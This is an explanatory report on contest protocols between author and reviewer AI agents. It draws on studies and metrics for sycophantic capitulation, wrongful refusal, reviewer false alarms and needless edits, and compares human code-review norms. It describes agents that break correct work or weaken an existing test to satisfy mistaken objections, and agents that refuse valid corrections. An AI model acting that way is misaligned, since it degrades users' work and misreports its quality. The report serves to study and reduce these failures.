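# Protocols that let author agents contest reviewer objections

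## Author agents, reviewer agents and mistaken objections

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing its own output with little or no human help. Developers often assign two agents to one job. The author agent writes the code or text, and the reviewer agent inspects it and raises objections, which are specific claims that something is wrong or missing. The reviewer does not edit anything itself. The author agent then revises the work and the reviewer inspects it again. They repeat this until the reviewer has no more objections or they reach the limit on rounds.

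Having a reviewer agent check an author agent's work copies human code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code. A human author who thinks the reviewer is wrong can say so, but an author agent is often told to fix whatever the reviewer objects to, and it may break correct work in the attempt. A contest protocol specifies what an objection must contain, how the author may answer, who decides and when the dispute stops.

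### The default instruction

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, describes a simple version of the loop. An implementer wrote a bug fix, a reviewer commented on it and a fixer addressed the comments, each in a separate session with no shared conversation. The fixer took over the author's role without having written the code. Its default instruction was "Fix the issues identified in the review comments." This wording presupposes that every issue is real, so an agent that follows it literally can only change the code and cannot report that an issue is mistaken.

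A prompt printed in *Adversarial Review* (2026) is more elaborate but has the same gap. Several reviewers inspect the code separately, and a Meta-Reviewer agent weighs their reports and returns "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the author must apply the Meta-Reviewer's suggestions to the existing fix. The loop runs for at most two rounds, and if the second ends in rejection, the author revises the fix again but no reviewer sees the revision.

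### An illustration: two objections to a cache fix

The following illustrative case adapts *Models should verify each other*, the slides for a September 2026 lecture in Emmett Witchel's UT Austin course *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering*.

A web service holds data for several customer organisations, its tenants, and keeps recently used records in a cache, a fast temporary store. It stores each record under a key made up of only the user number. Tenant A and tenant B both have a user 7, so a request from B's user 7 can return the record of A's user 7. An author agent fixes the leak by adding the tenant to the key, so the two records are now stored under (A, 7) and (B, 7). The change includes a test that creates user 7 under both tenants and checks that the entries stay separate. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

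The reviewer agent raises two objections:

- No test covers two tenants that share a user number. This is mistaken. The test exists, and because it fails on the old code it does detect the leak.
- Deletion still uses the user number alone. This one is right (and it is an invention, absent from the slides). A request to delete the record of A's user 7 looks under 7, finds nothing, and leaves the record in the cache.

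An author told to "fix the issues identified" has to act on both objections. That is the correct response to the deletion bug. For the test, it might be harmless if the author only adds a second test that does the same job, though this would use some extra tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for). But the author might instead rewrite the existing test to satisfy the reviewer, and the new version might pass on the old code too. The project would then have lost its protection against the original leak.

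That last outcome is wrongful capitulation, in which the author breaks correct work in response to a mistaken objection. The opposite error is wrongful refusal, in which the author leaves a real defect in place despite a valid objection, for instance by pointing to its passing tests without changing the deletion code. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) calls the first error a false reversal and the second a missed correction, and judges both by whether the disputed requirement holds after the author responds. An unnecessary edit is therefore not a false reversal if the requirement still holds, and a repair that fails is still a missed correction. It is a different failure when an agent responds to a fair objection by changing more than the reviewer asked for and breaks correct work, as happened to one bug fix in Imbue's trial.

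### From self-criticism to separate reviewers

The early systems had no separate reviewer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it and then used the feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Maths scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

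Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in maths and code optimisation by hand and found that most came from faulty feedback. They traced 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place and 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% came from a bad implementation of good feedback.

Some of the best early gains from self-correction came from experiments that compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) tested the loop with and without this answer key on a set of school maths problems. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's score to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to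 89.0%. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to turn a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Three copies of the model that criticised one another reached 83.0% after two rounds of debate, while a simple majority vote over the same number of independent answers reached 88.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that successful self-correction depends on preventing changes from right to wrong, which is what a contest protocol is meant to do without an answer key.

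*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reaches a more positive conclusion, citing results in which models corrected more answers than they made wrong. A critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concludes that self-correction can work when the model has reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

Separate reviewers are one way to bring in outside feedback. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) traces the move in code review to systems such as CodeAgent, which divides a review among specialised agents under a supervising one. Witchel's slides give three reasons for using separate reviewers: an author that rechecks its own work starts from its own diagnosis, a model can repeat the blind spots of its model family, and a helpful tone drifts towards approval. A fresh agent, preferably a different model, starts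 from the code. This makes a second model's opinion more independent but doesn't make it reliable.

### Why reviewers err

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current models. It collected 1,090 wrong implementations that coding agents had submitted as finished, paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent, and had ten models judge every implementation. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models, including the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model told the two versions apart in more than 19% of the pairs. These were hard cases, since the coding agents had missed the mistakes too, but such cases are where a reviewer is most needed.

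A reviewer raises a false alarm when it rejects correct work, and the way a developer asks for the review can make false alarms more common. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy solutions to short programming tasks, with no tests to run. In one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when asked only whether the code met the requirement, 58.5% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73.2% when it had to supply a fix as well. Other models' rejection rates changed less, and one model became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict. The models are older now and the tasks were small, but most people would ask for explanations and fixes in a review prompt.

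The content of the false alarms matters more for a contest protocol than their number. Of the 4,190 mistaken rejections that Jin and Chen sorted by reason, 48.2% claimed faulty logic, often without a checkable counterexample, and 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task never stated. Complaints about style were rare. Recent reviewers that can run code make slightly different mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude 5.5 reviewers rejected 6–20% of correct patches, depending on model and setting. Language models classified the 27 false alarms. Eighteen described a real flaw that the project's official fix shares, and 15 (the groups overlap) demanded more than the issue asked for. Such objections are partly true, so they are harder to dismiss than invented ones.

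A reviewer can find a real fault and still propose the wrong repair. In the engineering-design system described in *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), one suggested correction introduced a new error. The loop recovered because it ran the program again, and the failed run exposed the error.

### Why authors yield

Training is part of the explanation. Developers tune models on human ratings, and *XYEval* (2026) summarises research in which this process rewards agreement, so models learn to agree with the user rather than tell the truth, a tendency usually called sycophancy. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) adds that such models tend to comply when a correction comes from an authoritative prompt, and a review comment with an order to fix the problem is a prompt of this kind.

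Models sometimes change their answers under very little pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and a user's false counter-claim reversed 13–27.5% of correct judgments. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) attributes such reversals to the cue that the earlier answer was wrong, not to the substance of the critique. Without that cue, criticism of the reasoning overturned no correct answers from GPT-4T or GPT-5.2, though the sample was only 20 correct cases per model.

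Bui studied agents that had real evidence about their work. In one example, an agent's code passed all 153 of its tests, but the agent rewrote it and broke three tests after a simulated user complained without naming a failing case. Bui's explanation is that an agent discounts its earlier checks once it has read a complaint. Its confidence drops by the same amount whether the work is right or wrong, so the drop does not indicate whether the complaint is correct. On one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism led five Gemini models to break between 8.9% and 28.4% of the requirements that the work had satisfied, depending on the model.

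Peer pressure may also mislead models more easily than it corrects them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers to multiple-choice questions. Compared with divided peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that turned wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that turned right only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Some of the gap probably arises because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped.

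The one result on the other side comes from strong models doing real coding. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct submissions had failed verification. About 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. The damage added up over 20 successive requests, and when half of the correct submissions were falsely rejected, most of the benefit of having a checker was gone. But breaking the work in 2% of false alarms is still far below Bui's figures. Perhaps a bare "verification failed" does little harm because it gives the author no specific change to make. A reviewer agent that names a line, a reason and a repair applies a different kind of pressure, which neither the simulated users nor the simulated peers reproduce well.

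Bui tried to fix this by telling author agents to resist objections. They gave in to fewer mistaken objections, but only because they rejected valid ones too. In the cache example, such an agent would keep both its good test and its deletion bug.

### Five questions for a contest protocol

A useful protocol must handle the two cache objections differently, without anyone telling the author beforehand which one is right. Any set of rules for the loop settles five questions, whether explicitly or by omission.

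1. What must accompany an objection? The reviewer may owe the author no more than a claim, or it may have to point to a line, or supply a test that fails on the current code.
2. What does the author record or check? It might note which tests passed, and how sure it is, before it reads the objection. It might also have to reach a certain level of confidence before it may revise, a rule known as a confidence gate.
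3. How may the author reply? By an edit alone, or also by a rebuttal, a reasoned answer that disputes the objection before any change. Witchel's slides, for instance, list pushing back among the permitted responses.
4. Who decides when the two disagree? It could be the author, the reviewer, or an adjudicator, meaning a third agent or a person who rules on the dispute.
5. When does it stop? There may be a cap on rounds, and there may be escalation, which hands whatever is still in dispute to a person.

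The two default loops answer them like this:

| Question | Imbue's default prompt | The prompt in *Adversarial Review* |
|---|---|---|
| What accompanies an objection? | A review comment | Labelled fields, including suggestions |
| What must the author record or check before revising? | Nothing | Nothing |
| How may the author reply to an objection? | By editing | By editing |
| Who decides? | The reviewer, whose comments stand | The Meta-Reviewer |
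| When does it stop? | After one revision | After at most two rounds |

The Meta-Reviewer might reject the objection about the missing test before it reaches the author. If it doesn't, the author has no way to point out where the test is, even though no other participant knows.

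## Scoring a protocol on both kinds of error

A trial that measures only one kind of error can give a perfect score to an author agent nobody would want to use. If the trial counts only how often the author breaks correct work in response to a mistaken objection, an agent that ignores every objection scores perfectly, even though it never fixes anything. An agent that obeys every objection would score perfectly in a trial that counts only refusals of valid objections, but it edits correct work whenever the reviewer is wrong.

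### Four outcomes and two rates

Bui scores each disputed requirement separately. A test suite or other evaluator establishes whether the work met the requirement before the author read the objection, and whether it does so after the author has responded. There are four possible outcomes:

| Before the objection | Requirement met afterwards | Requirement not met afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Met, so the objection is mistaken | Correct work kept | Wrongful capitulation |
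| Not met, so the objection is valid | Defect fixed | Wrongful refusal, or a failed repair |

The capitulation rate, *c*, is the share of mistaken objections that end with the requirement broken. The refusal rate, *r*, is the share of valid objections that end with the defect still there. The refusal rate includes failed repairs, so it can make an author look more stubborn than it is. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and reviewed its own answers. As reviewer, it rejected 41 of its 48 wrong answers. As author, it then corrected 9 of those 41, left 9 unchanged and replaced 23 with different wrong answers. The refusal rate is therefore 32 in 41, or 78%, but the author stood by its answer only nine times, and making it more willing to accept criticism could have helped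 only in those nine cases.

Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*)) / 2

An author that ignores every objection has *c* = 0 and *r* = 1, so it scores 0.5. An author that obeys every objection also scores 0.5 if its edits always break correct work and always fix defects. In practice it would break correct work less often, since many needless edits are harmless. Bui produced an author that ignores objections by accident. In one variant, a fixed rule stopped the agent from changing anything it was at least 75% confident about. Balanced accuracy on patch reviews, which had ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 across the four models tested, fell to about 0.5 for all of them.

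### Expected loss and the break-even point

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly and gives mistaken and valid objections equal weight. Real projects may differ on both. Suppose that a share *q* of the objections reaching the author are valid. Let *B* be the cost of breaking correct work, *M* the cost of missing a real defect, and *K* the protocol's running cost per objection in tokens and time, all in the same unit. The expected loss per objection is then

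*L* = (1 − *q*) × *B* × *c* + *q* × *M* × *r* + *K*

Bui gives this formula without the running cost and uses *q* for the share of mistaken objections instead. When *q* is one half, *B* and *M* are both 1, and there is no running cost, the loss is one minus the balanced accuracy.

Now compare a default protocol (with rates *c*₁ and *r*₁ and running cost *K*₁) with a stricter one (*c*₂, *r*₂ and *K*₂) that leads to fewer capitulations but more refusals. Switching to the stricter protocol saves (1 − *q*) × *B* × (*c*₁ − *c*₂) in broken work. It costs *q* × *M* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) in missed defects, plus the extra running cost *K*₂ − *K*₁. The saving and the cost are equal when

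*q* = [*B*(*c*₁ − *c*₂) − (*K*₂ − *K*₁)] / [*B*(*c*₁ − *c*₂) + *M*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)]

The stricter protocol is better when the share of valid objections is below this value. If it improves both rates, it is better at every *q* unless the running cost outweighs the gain.

In one of Bui's experiments, five Gemini models each handled 20 finished reports and calculations, of which 15 were correct but drew mistaken criticism and 5 were flawed and drew valid criticism. With an ordinary prompt, the models broke the correct drafts in 41 of 75 trials (54.7%) and fixed the flawed drafts in 24 of 25 (96%). When they recorded their claims and confidence before reading the criticism, they broke 9 of 75 (12.0%) and fixed 23 of 25 (92%). Balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

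The stricter protocol lowered the capitulation rate by 0.427 and raised the refusal rate by 0.04. If both errors are equally bad and the protocol adds no work, the break-even point is 0.427 / (0.427 + 0.04), so the stricter protocol is better when fewer than about 91% of objections are valid. If a missed defect is five times as bad as a broken draft, the 0.04 becomes 0.2 and the break-even point drops to about 68%. If the stricter protocol's extra work on each objection is a twentieth as bad as a broken draft, the break-even point for equally bad errors falls from 91% to 81%.

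These break-even points are very uncertain because valid fixes fell by only one case out of 25. If the two sets of 25 were independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the change in valid fixes would run from a gain of about 12 percentage points to a loss of about 21. With a 21-point loss, the break-even point is 67% if both kinds of error count equally and 29% if a missed defect counts five times as much. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the 25 trials used only five different flawed drafts.

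The size of the improvement also depends on the share of objections that are valid. In the experiment, only a quarter were valid, and the share of drafts that passed after review rose from 58% to 89%. If 90% had been valid, the same two error rates would have produced a rise from 91% to only 92%.

### What share of objections is valid?

A team can estimate *q* from three numbers: the share *w* of the submitted work that is defective, the reviewer's catch rate *d* (the share of defective work it rejects) and its false-alarm rate *f*. By Bayes' rule,

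*q* = *w* × *d* / (*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*)

Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, one of the reviewer settings that Shen and colleagues tested, rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches (a catch rate of 52.7%) and 2 of 35 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 5.7%). About 16.7% of the benchmark patches that the study sampled from were wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, the reviewer would correctly reject 88 of the 167 wrong ones and mistakenly reject 48 of the 833 correct ones, so about 65% of its rejections would be valid. If half of the patches were wrong, about 90% of its rejections would be valid.

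If 65% of the reviewer's objections are valid, the stricter protocol in the worked example scores much better when both kinds of error count equally, and slightly better when missed defects count five times as much. If 90% are valid, the two protocols score about the same with equal weights, and the stricter one is clearly worse with the five-to-one weighting. A weaker reviewer strengthens the case for letting the author push back. Haiku 5.5 at medium effort caught 20 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 7 of the 35 correct ones, so only about 27% of its rejections would be valid if 16.7% of patches were wrong. The example combines two unrelated experiments, one on code reviewers and the other on simulated users criticising reports, so it illustrates the calculation but doesn't predict how any real pair of agents would do.

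The false-alarm rate also rests on only two false alarms. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%, which alone would put *q* anywhere between 87% and 36%. The calculation also assumes that a rejection of defective work names the right defect. Across all the settings in the study, 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the failing test checks, 23 named it in part and 36 named something else. Some of the others reported a different real defect, so 146 is a minimum for the number of valid rejections. If only that share (71%) of Opus's rejections of defective work counted as valid, *q* would be about 46% instead of 65%.

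The share also changes as the loop runs. If the author fixes most of the real defects in the first round, the reviewer has fewer left to find in the second but may raise false alarms as often as before. With only 5% of the work still defective, the same Opus setting would be right in about a third of its rejections. A protocol that is too strict for the first round could therefore suit a later one.

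### Disputes left undecided

Some protocols let an agent leave the question open. A reviewer may answer "uncertain", and an author may ask for a failing case or escalate the dispute to a person. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses two more measures to account for reviewers' undecided cases. Coverage is the share of cases the reviewer decides, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Undecided cases still count in the denominators of the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so a reviewer cannot raise its catch rate by abstaining on difficult defects.

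The same measures work for a contest protocol. Suppose one protocol decides all of 100 disputes and gets 15 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its risk is 15%. Another decides 60, gets 6 wrong and sends the other 40 to a person, so its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. If the person is always right, the second protocol makes nine fewer errors but requires 40 referrals. It is worth using only if a referral is less than 9/40, or 22.5%, as bad as an error.

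Coverage and risk can still mislead when the sample is unbalanced. Guo and colleagues tested a review system that runs automatic checks before consulting a model. The system decided 89% of 121 coding-agent submissions, with a risk of 33%. It rejected 76% of the defective submissions but also 66% of the acceptable ones. Since 89 of the 121 were defective, rejecting everything would have given full coverage and a risk of only 26%.

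### Needless edits

Adding a duplicate test in the cache example would still count as keeping correct work. Needless edits like this can be far more common than breakages. In one of Bui's coding experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash edited files after 16 of 20 mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement after one of them.

An edit that breaks no test may still change how a program behaves. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. They undid one block of changed lines at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by suppressing an error on some nearby input. The rate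 was slightly higher, at 14%, in human developers' patches for the same bugs, so some unneeded editing is normal, and some of the blocks counted as unneeded are useful code that the tests don't cover.

That study had no reviewer, but its method would also work with one. An experimenter could undo each change the author made after an objection and see whether any test fails. It seems best to report the result as a third number beside *c* and *r*, because counting every needless edit as a capitulation would penalize an extra test as heavily as a broken feature.

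### Pass rates that hide offsetting errors

Many papers report only how much work was correct before and after a revision. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that such scores don't show how many answers were corrected and how many were broken. GPT-4 might have changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its mistakes, or broken 17 and fixed all 9.

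A large improvement can hide a lot of damage too. In Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on school maths by revising its answers. It corrected 381 and broke 44, but those 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had got right. The gain was possible only because the model had started with so many wrong answers. If a share *p* of the work is correct at the start and the author revises all of it,

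change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × recovery rate − *p* × harm rate

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers corrected and the harm rate is the share of right answers broken. Reitich works out what this means for stronger models. With 75% correct at the start, the recovery rate has to be more than three times the harm rate for revision to help. With 95% correct, it has to be more than 19 times as high, and if revision breaks more than one right answer in 19, not even a perfect recovery rate can make up for it.

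*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore reports churn, the number of items that changed in either direction, as well as the net change. Three corrections and two new errors give a net change of one and a churn of five. In *SIRIS* (2026), models reviewed their own judgments about simulation errors in research. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors and gained one point, while GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and 10 new errors and gained 12.

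A contest protocol can improve the pass rate while making the author agent less responsive to valid objections. In one of Bui's code-review experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash's final pass rate rose from 13.5% to 26.4% when it recorded its claims before review, but the share of valid bug reports after which it made no edit also rose, from 4 in 24 to 10 in 26. The protocol may still have been worth using, but the pass rate alone would not show this drawback.

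A low capitulation rate can also come from an author that rarely acts on objections. In Tanveer's self-review experiment, the reviewer wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The author changed only three of these, a capitulation rate of 17%, but all three became wrong. Making that author more responsive without improving the reviewer could turn many more correct answers into wrong ones, so it is worth reporting how often the author changes anything after a mistaken objection.

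### Hidden tests that ask too much or too little

All of these rates depend on hidden tests to establish whether an objection was valid. The tests usually come from the official fix, and they sometimes check details missing from the task description. One SWE-bench Verified task is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns the submitted values fails even though it stops the crash.

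*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language-model judges to look for overly strict tests. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On tasks with known labels, they had caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. When a model loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be incorrect, because forced loosening of tests that neither judge had flagged also let 29% of failed patches pass.

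If a reviewer demands a detail that the issue doesn't state but a hidden test checks, the objection counts as valid, and an author that rightly disputes it is scored as wrongly refusing. This affects the Bayes calculation above. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches in the study by Shen and colleagues, a model that checked the tests judged that the failing test checks something the issue did not require. Opus at medium effort rejected 15 of those 32, so about half of its 29 catches may have rested on objections that an author could fairly contest.

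Weak tests have the opposite effect. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an auditing program to write extra tests for patches that had passed every hidden test in SWE-bench Verified, and showed that 26.8% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix. An objection to one of those differences might be valid but still count as mistaken, and an author agent that ignored it would then get credit for keeping correct work. A careful experimenter would remove the doubtful tasks before the trial, or at least report the results with and without them.

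### Trials with only mistaken objections

Research on sycophancy often measures only whether a model gives in. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* uses one measure that counts any reversed judgment and another that counts only correct judgments abandoned after a false counter-claim. Neither measures how often a model refuses a valid correction. Counting every reversal as a failure can also be badly wrong. In *FIGS* (2026), 14 of the 25 reversals in scenarios where the user had a fair point were correct updates.

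Bui found that, across two sets of patch reviews, recording the author agent's assessment beforehand cut wrongful reversals from 12.2% to 0.02%. But that figure covers only requirements that the patch already satisfied, so an agent that never changed its assessment would have scored zero. Only the separate tests with valid criticism show that the method does more than make the agent change its assessment less often.

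*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures both sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions. It counts a model as stubborn if the model keeps its answer when a supplied passage supports a different one. However, the benchmark uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it tests whether a model accepts new information. It doesn't test whether a model admits its own mistake, which an author agent usually has to do when an objection is valid.

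Trials that start only with correct work can still show what causes damage. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the model also received material written by a second model, it broke 100. This is good evidence that extra input can hurt, but it cannot show whether the same input would have helped repair broken programs.

### Requirements for a fair trial

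To compare protocols fairly, an experimenter should give each one the same starting work. Tanveer had the author solve every problem once and sent that answer to each reviewer. In one comparison from Bui's hidden-test review, the groups started with different pass rates. Before review, 1.9% of patches passed in the default group and 9.4% in the group that recorded its claims and confidence. The final pass rates were 13.5% and 24.5%, so part of the gap existed before review.

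The trial also needs enough valid objections alongside the mistaken ones, and the two kinds should look alike. Bui's simulated users mostly made brief mistaken complaints with no failing case, so an author agent could do well by ignoring anything vague. Reviewer agents often give detailed reasons for mistaken objections, which is a harder test. Ideally, a trial would use real objections from reviewer agents and sort them into valid and mistaken afterwards.

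Shen and colleagues recommend that researchers state the relative weight of the two errors and the expected share of wrong patches in advance. Otherwise, researchers can easily pick weights that favour the new method. In their own study, Shen and colleagues also set a margin beforehand. Medium effort would count as good enough if it accepted at most 15 percentage points more wrong patches than high effort, with the whole confidence interval inside that limit. A trial of a stricter contest protocol could set a similar limit on lost fixes. The trial with 25 valid cases would have failed a 15-point limit because its interval reaches 21 points.

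Token use needs measuring too. Tanveer took token counts from the model providers and divided the extra tokens by the extra correct answers. A reviewer from another model family used about 24,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. Self-review used about 26,000, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The weakest reviewer doubled token use and changed no answers.

Error rates measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Reitich used measured rates to predict accuracy on new arithmetic problems, and was off by 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. When the new problems were all of one difficulty, the average error was 7.1 points. Estimating the rates separately for each difficulty level reduced that error to 3.8 points. A team that wants to use published rates for its own code should first check them on a sample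 of its own tasks, ideally sorted by type.

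## How human code reviewers and authors settle disagreements

Software teams had rules for disputed review comments long before agents began writing or reviewing code. On a site such as GitHub, an author proposes a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author replies or edits until someone with permission merges the change into the shared code. Under the guides published by Google and several open-source projects, an author must answer every comment but may decline it, an option that an agent told to fix every issue doesn't have.

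### The written norms

Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* advises that when an author disputes a suggestion, the reviewer should "first take a moment to consider if they are correct", because authors are often closer to the code and may understand it better. If the author's argument makes sense, including for code health (the long-term quality of the codebase), the reviewer should say so and drop the issue. Otherwise the reviewer should explain further, showing that they understood the author's reply and adding information about the reason for the request. If the improvement would justify the extra work, the reviewer should keep asking for it politely, even if that takes a few rounds.

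Tidyverse's *Handling pushback*, written for a family of R packages, repeats this advice almost word for word. It adds that reviewers should back their explanations with facts or official resources such as a style guide, and that they shouldn't argue over every small point of style when the change already improves the package.

Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* gives authors matching advice. They should always ask first, "Is the reviewer correct?" If they can't tell, the reviewer probably needs to clarify the comment. If they still think they are right, they should explain why and supply any context the reviewer lacks. Google's book chapter on code review adds that authors should treat each comment as a to-do item, which they must address but need not accept. Nobody should mark a comment resolved until both sides have had a chance to offer alternatives.

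Google also gives reviewers some rules for deciding who wins:

- Technical facts and data outweigh opinions and personal preferences.
- The style guide settles questions of style. Where it has no rule, the change should match the existing code, and if there is nothing to match, the author's style stands.
- If the author can show that several designs are equally valid, the reviewer accepts the author's choice.
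- The reviewer should approve a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health", even if it isn't perfect. Optional comments carry the label "Nit:".

If the author and reviewer still disagree, they should try to reach consensus, then talk in person or by video and record the result on the change. If that fails, they escalate, for example to the wider team, a technical lead, a code maintainer or an engineering manager. Tidyverse suggests asking a third team member to look over the review comments. Both guides warn against letting a change sit because two people can't agree.

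The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, gives objectors much more power. A code change normally needs three +1 votes and no −1 votes. A −1 from a qualified voter is a veto that only that voter can withdraw. The voter must supply "a technical justification showing why the change is bad", such as a security hole or a loss of speed. A veto without a justification "is invalid and has no weight".

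Apache's rule requires a reason for a veto (a −1 vote) but doesn't name anyone to judge whether the reason is true, so a voter with a technical but mistaken reason could block a change indefinitely. The Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, a page of rules for a project's management committee, partly remedies this by letting the committee's chair declare a −1 invalid if the reason is invalid.

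### How developers answer AI reviewers

According to research summarised in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), developers tend to treat comments from AI reviewers as advice and adopt them selectively.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how developers in 239 open-source projects replied to comments from CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews pull requests, between September 2023 and September 2025. They sorted 297 cases by hand and used GPT-5.1 to sort the rest, after checking that its labels mostly matched theirs. Of the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

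Developers rejected about a third of the answered CodeRabbit comments as invalid. These invalid comments accounted for 58.0% of the 17,500 rejections. False alarms made up 43.3% of all rejections, requests outside the scope of the change 10.0%, and points the developer had already dealt with 4.7%. The other 42.0% of rejections concerned valid suggestions that the developer didn't want. Some developers had chosen a simpler solution on purpose ("No error handling intended during this prototype phase"), and others preferred their own style.

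Even that third is uncertain. Only 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments got a reply, and developers may have acted on many of the others. GPT-5.1 also had to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or tagged a colleague, so a question to CodeRabbit would count as a rejection. The reasons for rejection come mainly from what developers wrote, so if a developer wrongly dismissed a real bug, the data would show a false alarm.

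In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the replies. They collected 54,713 comments by three coding agents in 341 Python projects. Project members had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 655 had a reply from the pull request's author. The researchers sampled 470 of these, covering all three agents and both experienced and occasional contributors. Two of the researchers then used open card sorting, grouping the discussions into categories drawn from the replies rather than fixed in advance.

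| Category | Discussions | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted feedback | 114 | Agreed or made the change, but left the thread open |
| Intentional design decision | 112 | Defended the code as deliberate |
| Incorrect suggestion | 67 | Corrected a false claim |
| Challenge to the feedback | 39 | Disagreed, or questioned the agent's claim |
| Needs further discussion | 36 | Asked for advice or more analysis |
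| Delegation | 31 | Passed the work to an agent or a colleague |
| Deferred | 25 | Postponed the change |
| Acceptable trade-off | 19 | Saw the point but kept the code |
| Missed existing fix | 12 | Pointed to code that already solved the problem |
| Low value | 11 | Dismissed the comment, sometimes sarcastically |

Four discussions fitted none of these.

One reply about an existing fix is a good example of a factual refutation. The agent had warned about a possible input problem, and the developer answered, "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." Anyone can check that answer by reading four lines of code. The author agent in the cache example needs to give an answer that can be checked in the same way when it points to its existing test. The reply that gave the study its title, in which a developer told Copilot to go home because it was drunk, contains nothing to check.

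An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong, either. More developers had accepted the comment (114) than had called it incorrect or pointed to an existing fix (79). But in 37 of the 112 design decisions, the developer said the existing behaviour was correct and intended, which is close to calling the objection mistaken.

Experienced and occasional contributors gave different reasons. Cynthia and colleagues counted the top 20% of contributors in each project, by pull requests written and reviewed, as core developers. Core developers defended a design decision in 29% of their discussions (81 of 284), compared with 17% (31 of 186) for other contributors. They called a suggestion incorrect less often, in 11% of discussions compared with 19%. The researchers suggest that people can spot a false claim without knowing a project well but need deeper knowledge to defend a design.

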